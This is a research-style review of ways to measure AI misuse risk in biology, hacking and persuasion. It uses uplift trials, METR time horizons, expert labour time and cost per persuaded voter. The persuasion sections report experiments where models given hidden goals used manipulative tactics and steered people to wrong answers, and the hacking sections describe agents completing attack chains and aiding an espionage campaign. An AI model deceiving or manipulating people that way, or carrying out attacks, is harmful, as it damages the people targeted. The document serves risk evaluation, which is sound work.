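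The scoring also affects how much uplift a trial can show. The main laboratory result gives no credit for passing only one or two of the three tasks. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even a perfect AI couldn't have produced a ratio above 1.8 on that task.

The laboratory trial could also understate what AI offers a determined attacker. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, which tests AI models, argues that many people are slow to learn how to use AI well, and that others may need months to build useful tools around a new model. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the AI to examine. But participants who used the AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice wouldn't obviously have helped. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as acquiring materials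 and setting up a laboratory, and AI might help more or less with these than with the tasks tested.

### Hacking with chatbots and with agents

AISI commissioned RAND to run a similar trial for hacking, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026). The researchers recruited 157 novices and more technical users and gave half of them AI chatbots, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three chains of challenges, each representing an attack from start to finish. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

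Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical users, but the estimates for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Calculating an uplift ratio from these gains would require the baseline rates.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started and continue. Similarly, in the laboratory, AI helped people begin tasks and get further through them but did not clearly help them finish.

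Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical users were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. If AI lets weaker participants finish, it adds slow finishers to the AI group, and the comparison understates how much AI speeds up a given person.

Four weeks after publishing these results, RAND published a second report that made them look out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models act as agents, running commands and reading the results themselves. A chatbot's user has to do both and report back. With models available to the public in April 2026, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants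 had been given eight hours. The researchers put no real hacking knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

The second report didn't include a new trial with people, so it didn't measure how much an agent helps a novice. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now complete the challenges. This is plausible because the researchers contributed so little, but some novices may be unable to install and run such a program. One model's attack was also faster and cheaper because it used changes that another model had made earlier to a target system. The targets had no active defenders, whom AI could also help.

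The difference between the reports shows how quickly an uplift trial's results can become outdated. According to the METR article, Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four leading AI models came out while it was running. The article proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies can run on every model.

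Agents have probably changed laboratory work less than hacking. An agent can carry out an entire cyberattack on a computer, but in a laboratory a person still has to handle the cells. The part of the laboratory trial most likely to have changed is DNA assembly, where the models made mistakes in sequences and lists of materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI systems built for biology already make fewer of these errors.

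### Whether novice uplift is the right thing to measure

Most of these trials recruited novices, and critics often object that experts matter more. A novice must succeed at many difficult stages to make a biological weapon, so AI that helps with a few of them may still leave that person far from finishing. A trained scientist may lack only one or two of the necessary skills, and could tell good AI advice from bad. Such a scientist might also use AI to design a new pathogen, which could do more damage than a known one.

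The uplift ratio can hide this. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and an expert's from 20% to 30%. The ratio is 5 for the novice and 1.5 for the expert. But AI adds 0.1 expected successes per expert attempt and only 0.004 per novice attempt, so it would take 25 novice attempts to add as much risk as one expert attempt. The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Zhang and colleagues emphasise this when they warn that AI widens the pool of people with access to rare knowledge. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would try, which uplift trials don't measure.

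There is some evidence on how uplift in hacking varies with skill. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared teams in a three-day contest with 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 were human-only. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

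The best teams already solve most of the challenges, which leaves little room for a high ratio, so experts may gain more from AI than this result suggests. Their benefit may be mainly in speed. Hack The Box found that elite teams combining AI with human direction finished challenges three to four times faster, but RAND found a larger gain in speed for novices. Neither finding is conclusive. RAND's difference could be due to chance, and Hack The Box didn't assign teams to AI at random, so the AI teams may have differed in skill from the start.

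*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions (2026)* analysed 2,299 chat messages to see how contestants used an AI assistant. Many teams planned to work alongside it but handed over whole tasks under time pressure. Whether this helped depended strongly on expertise, because skilled users gave the assistant better instructions with more technical detail. Skill therefore affects both how much help people need from a chatbot and how much they can get. The RAND rerun suggests that such instructions may matter less with agents, at least for challenges of the difficulty it tested.

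Trials with biology experts would be harder to run than trials with novices. According to the METR article, expert teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the goal is a new design rather than a known procedure. The research could itself produce dangerous knowledge, so it would also need closer oversight.

### Persuasion

The largest persuasion study here is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from AISI. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average, and again measured the shift in agreement.

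The researchers also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same AI, to measure what conversation adds. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 41% (2.94 percentage points) with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 52% (3.60 points) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by 10 or a little more. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

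These results give ratios of 1.41 and 1.52, but both sides of the comparison used AI. The ratios measure how much a campaign that already uses AI to write leaflets would gain by switching to AI conversations. Measuring the gain for a campaign with no AI would require a different baseline, such as leaflets written by its own staff.

In the same experiments, the AI's persuasiveness depended heavily on how people set it up. Telling a model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as possible, raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of the much larger GPT-4o. By comparison, the researchers estimate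 that training with ten times more computing power adds only about 1.6 points. Someone with modest resources and the right technique could therefore come close to the leading models' results. The same techniques also made the AI's claims less accurate, so part of the extra persuasion may have come from false information.

Other experiments compare AI with human persuaders. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding, tried to steer quiz takers towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers, with 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for the humans.

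The simple ratio for wrong answers is 1.3, but it includes people who would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. If people working alone got 30% of the questions wrong, for example, Claude would have raised that share by about 16 percentage points and the human persuaders by about 5, a ratio of 2.9. Claude's advantage shrank during the quiz as people found out that its advice was unreliable, whereas the human persuaders didn't lose influence in this way. A single short conversation may therefore overstate how well an AI can persuade the same person over time.

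The human persuaders in that study were ordinary online workers. The 2026 experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a much stronger baseline, elite debaters, and the AI systems were still about 1.6 times as persuasive.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, and others to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive them or invent facts. A baseline group read cards that also favoured one option.

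The researchers distinguish efficacy from propensity. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or act as the model urges, compared with the baseline group. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained such a tactic with instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% without them. Yet across the three subjects, the instructions made a significant difference to only three of twelve outcomes, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. A count of manipulative messages therefore can't replace a measure of their effect. The count is also uncertain because another AI model produced it, and on a set of difficult examples that model agreed with human judges only 57% of the time.

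Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios, but they also publish the number of people behind each result, so readers can calculate uplift-style ratios. These run from about 0.9 to 2.9. The highest is for people who already leaned towards an investment, of whom 49% came to favour it much more strongly after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 17% after reading the cards. The published odds ratio for this result is 4.8.

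For health supplements, 59% of people strengthened their preference after talking to the manipulative model, more than for investments. But 58% also did so after reading the cards, so the ratio is only 1.0. The supplement cards were reviews by other users, and the researchers suggest that people may have found these more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the investment cards. The ratio is lower for supplements than for investments largely because of what the baseline group read.

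### Can the results be compared?

| Trial | Baseline | Result with AI against baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory workflow | Novices with the internet | 5.2% against 6.6% completed it | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task | Novices with the internet | Estimate from a statistical model | 1.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based biology | Novices with the internet | About 17% against 5% correct | 3.4 |
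| Aguirre and colleagues, easiest attack | Novices without AI | 18 points more completed it | Not determined |
| Aguirre and colleagues, easiest attack | Technical users without AI | 5 points more completed it | Not determined |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | Message written by GPT-4.5 | About 10.5 against 6.9 points of opinion change | 1.5 |
| Liu, Salvi and colleagues, quiz | Paid human persuaders | 67.5% against 59.9% gave the intended answer | 1.1 |
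| Akbulut and colleagues, investments | Cards favouring one option | 49% against 17% strengthened their view | 2.9 |
| Akbulut and colleagues, supplements | Cards favouring one option | 59% against 58% strengthened their view | 1.0 |

Ranking the ratios in the last column would not show where AI is most dangerous, because the trials use different baselines. In the biology and hacking trials, the baseline is a person attempting the same task without AI, while in the persuasion trials it is a piece of text or a rival persuader. A strict measure of uplift would require giving AI to some campaigners and not to others, which none of the persuasion trials did.

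The laboratory and hacking trials are the most alike. In both, people with little experience attempted a long sequence of tasks that few could finish, and some were randomly given chatbots from 2025. AI raised success rates on the easiest part of each trial by similar amounts, about 14 percentage points for growing cells and 18 points for novices completing the easiest attack. Treating these gains as equal uplift towards real harm assumes that growing cells is as large a part of making a biological weapon as the easiest attack is of a real cyberattack, which neither trial tested.

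The safeguards also differed. The laboratory participants used models without safety classifiers, while half of the AI users in the hacking trial met at least one refusal. The laboratory result is therefore closer to what the models can do, while the hacking result is closer to what the companies let people do with them. Safeguards don't always hinder users much, however. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty with them.

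One comparison that works in all three domains is to divide what the AI achieves alone by what an untrained person achieves alone. On the human-pathogens test, the models averaged 41.1% and novices with the internet 10.4%, a ratio of 4.0. In the experiment with elite debaters, the AI systems were 2.8 times as persuasive as ordinary crowd workers. On RAND's harder attack chains, the agent always succeeded and people without AI almost never did, so the ratio is very large or undefined.

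This puts hacking first, biology second and persuasion last, but the order depends on several assumptions. The comparison sets hacking results from 2026 agents against biology results from 2025 models. It treats a test score as equivalent to a completed attack, although knowing about pathogens is much further from causing harm. It also treats untrained people as equally unskilled in each domain, but most adults have been persuading others all their lives and have never studied virology or broken into a computer. The lower ratio for persuasion may therefore reflect people's existing skill as much as the AI's ability.

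## Expert labour time and the length of tasks an AI can complete

Expert labour time is the time a skilled human would need to do a task. It is a useful measure of difficulty because an hour is the same unit in every domain, and because it works for an AI acting alone, so nobody has to decide how unskilled the baseline actor should be. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used it to introduce the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

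### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they do each task as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. (For two attempts, that is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.) METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

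METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times, checks for cheating, and records how often it succeeds. A logistic curve relates success to the logarithm of task length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{\beta}$. The average slope on METR's original software tasks was about 0.6, so a task twice as long had about 1.8 times the odds of failure.

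A small invented example shows how the fit works. The last column is the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

| Task length | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 1.8 |
| 1 hour | 65% | 0.6 |
| 4 hours | 35% | −0.6 |
| 16 hours | 14% | −1.8 |

The log-odds fall by 1.2 each time task length quadruples, or 0.6 per doubling, so β is 0.6. They cross zero halfway between one and four hours on the logarithmic scale, which puts the 50% horizon at two hours. For an 80% success rate, the log-odds must be about 1.4, which this AI reaches on 24-minute tasks. Real results don't fall exactly on a line, so the fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

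The same AI therefore has a horizon of two hours or 24 minutes, depending on the required success rate. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average across tasks, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may consistently complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

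### How reliable the general figures are

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) gives the most recent figures. Public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

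The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were too short by half, every horizon would be too short by half, but the doubling time would stay the same. The horizons are less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Comparing domains requires the horizons, so it relies on the less certain estimates.

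Long tasks are the main difficulty in measuring time horizons. METR's revised task suite of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The revision, which also changed the software used to run the tests, raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered one GPT-4 version's from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Better estimates are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

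The same proportional increase in horizon may also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AIs on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

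Time horizons on real work may be much shorter than those on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the longer horizons from an index of many benchmarks, and the extrapolation may account for some of the gap. METR's tests also point to a weakness outside checkable tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

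### Hacking

Of the three domains, only cybersecurity has published time horizons. They range from six minutes to more than ten hours, and much of that spread reflects differences in method.

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's approach to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. The shortest were terminal commands that take an expert about a second, and the longest was a capture-the-flag puzzle that took the fastest team 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software, and the horizon was doubling roughly every five months.

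Peters self-funded this work and estimated most of the human times, often with help from AI. Each model had one attempt per task and could take at most 15 or 25 actions on a puzzle. The only competition records were "first blood" times, which show when the first team solved each puzzle, and Peters also used these as reference points for estimating the others. If an elite team solves a puzzle in 6 minutes and an ordinary professional needs 30, an AI that solves such puzzles half the time has a horizon of either 6 or 30 minutes, depending on whose time is used. When a reader raised this, Peters agreed that it could explain much of the gap with METR.

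In 2026, the safety research firm Lyptus Research published a larger study that covered the same five benchmarks plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use flaws in real software. Lyptus also built a set of 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours, and that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019.

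Three hours is thirty times Peters's six minutes, but the models in the two studies were released only about ten months apart. At the Lyptus trend of one doubling every 5.7 months, progress would account for a factor of about three. Unless progress was much faster than that, the remaining factor of about ten comes from differences in method, including the human timings, the choice of tasks and the limits on the AI.

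The AI is usually limited to a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The Lyptus figure of three hours comes from runs with a limit of two million tokens per task. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers gave it ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. Some of that increase may come from the second try, because the model kept its earlier successes and retried only its failures. A fair test of the larger budget would rerun every task.

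AISI measures time horizons at a stricter success rate, 80%, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under these conditions. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months.

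| Estimate | Success rate | Limit per task | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, best models of mid-2025 | 50% | 15 or 25 actions on puzzles | 6 minutes | 5 months |
| Lyptus, best models of early 2026 | 50% | 2 million tokens | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| Lyptus, failed tasks rerun | 50% | 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours | Not given |
| AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

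The AISI and Lyptus results are probably consistent, even though they look far apart. If METR's slope of 0.6 for software tasks also holds for hacking, a task length of 16 minutes at 80% success corresponds to about 80 minutes at 50% success. Sonnet 4.5 came out between four and five months before Opus 4.6, which is enough time for about one doubling, to 2 hours 40 minutes. Peters's estimate is therefore the outlier, although all three doubling times are similar.

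These tests are now too easy to measure newer models well. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. When AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that models can be compared over time, but acknowledges that this understates what they can do. A well-funded attacker would have no reason to stop at the limit, and AISI found that models were still improving at 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. A published cyber horizon therefore depends on the token budget, and comparing it with a horizon in another domain would require a similar budget in both.

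### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon makes sense only where longer tasks are harder for the AI. METR tested this on nine existing benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. One model can therefore have very different horizons in different domains, which is the sort of result a common metric should show.

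However, the method failed on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos between 30 minutes and an hour. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. METR suspects that answering questions about longer videos takes no more steps, so the extra length doesn't make them harder. It excluded benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (a slope below 0.25). For these, it suggests that a plain percentage score may be more informative.

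Payment was no better as a measure of difficulty. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded was not significantly related to how much the client had paid. A client may pay more for a task because it is long, urgent or tedious, even if it isn't hard for an AI.

None of the nine benchmarks covered persuasion or laboratory biology. METR listed ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, as a possible later experiment.

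### Biology

Nobody appears to have published a time horizon for biological tasks relevant to weapons. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on parts of the work of assembling viral DNA, has some of what such an estimate would need. The researchers recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, gave them up to five hours per task and ran each model ten times on the same tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the leading models matched or beat these experts on well-documented procedures and had mixed results where the work required biological creativity, but did not automate the whole process.

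These results are accuracy scores. The five hours are a time limit, which would be the same whether a task takes an expert one hour or all five. An expert who would have needed eight hours counts as having failed. The same problem rules out using the time limits in the novice study by Zhang and colleagues as task lengths, such as 1.5 hours for questions on human pathogens and six hours for a broader set of biology problems.

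Measuring a time horizon also requires tasks of widely varying length. *BixBench3* (2026), which tests agents on computational biology at the scale of a research study, describes most earlier biology benchmarks as relatively short, consisting of questions or isolated analyses. Models took an average of 11 to 18 minutes per problem on one of them, but this doesn't indicate how long a biologist would need. In software, the SWE-Marathon benchmark already has 20 projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Timing computational biologists on a similar range of projects would be costly but straightforward.

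Laboratory work is harder to fit into the method because the time it takes depends partly on things an AI can't supply. For example, a procedure might need two hours of design, one hour at the bench and three days for cells to grow. It lasts 75 hours but requires only three hours of expert labour, of which a language model can do at most the two hours of design. A better model might design an experiment that needs fewer rounds, but it can't make the cells grow faster. Materials are a separate obstacle, because expert labour can't replace a reagent that a supplier refuses to sell.

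Expert labour time measures how much skilled work a task contains, but it also doesn't distinguish skill that someone can pass on in text from skill that a person has to learn through hands-on practice. An expert may need only an hour at the bench because of years of practice, while a novice may fail at the same step however long they spend on it. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had up to 156 hours, and hardly any finished.

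A biological horizon would therefore be most meaningful for the digital part of the work, such as design, data analysis and planning, where the uplift trials also found larger gains. The division between digital and bench work can shift, however. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that plans gene-editing experiments and that junior researchers have used to make successful edits. The review also reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert at laboratory automation tasks. Where a robot can do the bench work, the expert's task becomes programming the robot, which testers can time like any other programming job. For other bench work, a long digital horizon would exaggerate how much of a project an AI can do.

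### Persuasion

The length of a conversation in a persuasion test doesn't show how hard the task is, because the test's designers usually set it in advance. A persuader may have ten minutes with someone who is undecided about a minor regulation and the same time with someone who has opposed abortion for decades, but the second person is far harder to persuade. METR bases a task's length on how long successful attempts take. This method is hard to apply to persuasion because no amount of time is sure to change a committed person's mind.

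Longer conversations may be easier for the persuader, because they leave more time for arguments. Suppose an AI persuades 20% of people in five minutes and 30% in twenty. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% point at about three hours. But this AI does better in conversations longer than three hours, whereas a time horizon is meant to mark the length beyond which an AI does worse.

Canvasser-hours per changed mind would be a better time-based unit. If a canvasser has four conversations an hour and changes one mind in every twenty conversations, each changed mind takes five hours of work. An AI that changes 100 minds has done the equivalent of 500 canvasser-hours. This measure has a true zero and tracks an outcome campaigns want, but it doesn't capture how difficult the work is. It also depends on how long canvassers take to find someone willing to talk, which can affect the result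 more than their skill at persuasion.

In an experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI systems were 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters and 2.8 times as persuasive as crowd workers. If conversations of equal length are the unit of work, ten minutes of AI conversation had roughly the effect of 16 minutes of a debater's time or 28 minutes of a crowd worker's. This conversion adds no information about how persuasive the AI is, and it assumes that the human spends the extra time talking to additional people. A debater who spent 16 minutes with one listener might achieve little more than in ten.

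Statisticians can also estimate a task's difficulty without measuring how long it takes. METR's curve is a special case of item response theory, which exam designers use to infer how hard a question is from which students get it right. Researchers could apply it to persuasion by having many human and AI persuaders argue about the same set of beliefs, then ranking the beliefs by how rarely anyone changes them. An AI's score would be the difficulty of the beliefs it changes half the time. This would be a sensible scale for persuasion, but it wouldn't be in hours, so the scores couldn't be compared directly with those for hacking.

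The work behind a persuasion campaign fits METR's definition of a task. A campaign professional might spend two weeks researching an audience, drafting messages, testing them and revising the plan. Researchers could time professionals on such projects and see which projects an AI completes. Judging the AI's success would require expert judgement or a trial on a real audience, while METR's automatically scored tasks need neither. There seems to be no published time horizon for this kind of work.

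### The longest task and the total amount of work

A time horizon describes the hardest task an AI can do, whereas labour replaced is the total amount of human work it saves. METR's example is a set of 1,000 separate mathematics problems that take an hour each. For the time horizon, this is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because anyone could split it among 1,000 people. For labour replaced, it is 1,000 hours of work, less whatever time people spend on the AI:

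$$\text{labour replaced} = \text{tasks completed} \times \text{expert hours per task} - \text{human hours spent setting up and checking}$$

An AI that completes 2,000 half-hour tasks in a week, with 100 hours of human checking, replaces a net 900 hours of labour, even if its time horizon is no more than an hour. An AI that completes one 40-hour project with two hours of checking replaces only 38 hours, but it can complete a project that is too long for the first AI.

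Persuasion depends mainly on the total amount of work. Almost any adult can hold one conversation, and AI's advantage is that it can hold a very large number at once. A pathogen project depends more on the longest task an AI can complete, because its stages build on one another and many partial attempts don't add up to a finished project.

Expert labour time and the length of tasks an AI can complete both matter in hacking. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had AI agents write more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. Heelan concludes that the number of tokens a group can process, rather than the number of hackers it employs, may soon limit how many exploits it can develop and how many networks it can break into. A group could then expand its hacking by spending more on computing, even if its model could not complete longer tasks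 than before.

Few published estimates exist of how much labour AI has replaced in real attacks. Peters's follow-up note, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), cites Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations in a state-sponsored espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets. If AI also did 80% to 90% of the work measured in hours, the attackers would have needed only 10% to 20% as much labour per target, and the same team could have attacked five to ten times as many targets. But AI's share of the hours may have been smaller, because people may have kept the slowest decisions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that METR has begun analysing records of coding agents' work to estimate how much time the agents save. Similar records from security testing could give a better estimate for hacking.

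### An hour of work and the danger it adds

The harm that an hour of expert labour makes possible differs between domains, partly because experts are easier to recruit in some than in others. A campaign that needs more canvassers can advertise for them, so an AI that replaces 100 hours of canvassing mostly saves wages. Someone planning to start an epidemic can't openly recruit a virologist, so 100 hours of virology from an AI could provide expertise that this person had no other way to get.

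Failure also sets an attacker back more in some domains than in others. A hacker can usually see at once whether an exploit works, and can run the AI again if it doesn't. Four independent attempts with a 50% chance each give a 94% chance of at least one success. Retrying helps less when the AI fails certain tasks every time, as GPT-5 did with a third of those near its horizon, or when defenders notice the first attempt. In biology, an attacker may learn that a design was wrong only after weeks of laboratory work. The relevant figure might therefore be the 50% horizon for hacking an undefended system, and a horizon at 80% or higher for biology. With a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon.

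The danger from a longer horizon also depends on how much of a project is left for a human to do. Some models now complete all 14 hours of expert work in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, so the user doesn't have to do any of it. In a hypothetical biological project that requires 1,000 hours of expert labour, an AI might be able to do 900. That is far more labour than the AI replaces in the network attack, but the project still fails if the remaining 100 hours require laboratory skills that the user doesn't have.

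## Cost of producing a given effect or harm

Expert hours leave out much of what an attacker has to pay for, such as advertising, computing and laboratory materials. Cost per effect includes them all, along with the money spent on failed attempts:

$$\text{cost per effect} = \frac{\text{total spending, including failed attempts}}{\text{outcomes achieved}}$$

AI's contribution is how much it lowers this cost, so measuring it requires knowing the cost of the same outcome with and without AI. For example, if changing a vote costs a campaign $100 without AI and $50 with it, AI has halved the cost.

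Failed attempts often account for most of the spending. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. At $10 an attempt and a 1% success rate, a success costs $1,000 on average, though counting only the successful attempt would give $10. Halving the cost of an attempt or doubling the success rate would lower the average to $500.

A search for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, had an even lower success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions in simulated smart contract exploits* reports that AI agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. The search cost about $3,476 with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is $1.22 per contract but $1,738 per flaw. Exploiting both flaws would have earned $3,694, an average profit of $109 per flaw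 after the cost of the search. If the agents had found only one, the search would probably have lost money.

### The price of a changed mind

The most detailed cost estimates for persuasion come from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 participants. In the first, either a chatbot (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) or a three-minute video of a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The second compared a newer model with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three political issues. Chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, each raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later.

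A campaign also has to reach people, and few will seek out a political chatbot. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to one and compared the cost with that of unskippable YouTube ads.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
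| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version gives a range of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots. A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who supports a policy in a survey, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote.

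Almost all of the chatbot's cost comes from reaching people. The first Meta campaign spent $199.74 on advertisements to get 55 conversations, while running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. If the model had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen only from $74 to about $73.

The estimates also depend on what counts as a conversation. The $53 figure counts anyone who wrote at least one message to the chatbot. Counting only people who wrote at least two would raise it to about $73. The typical participant in the experiments wrote four messages, so people who clicked on an advertisement may have changed their minds less than the calculation assumes.

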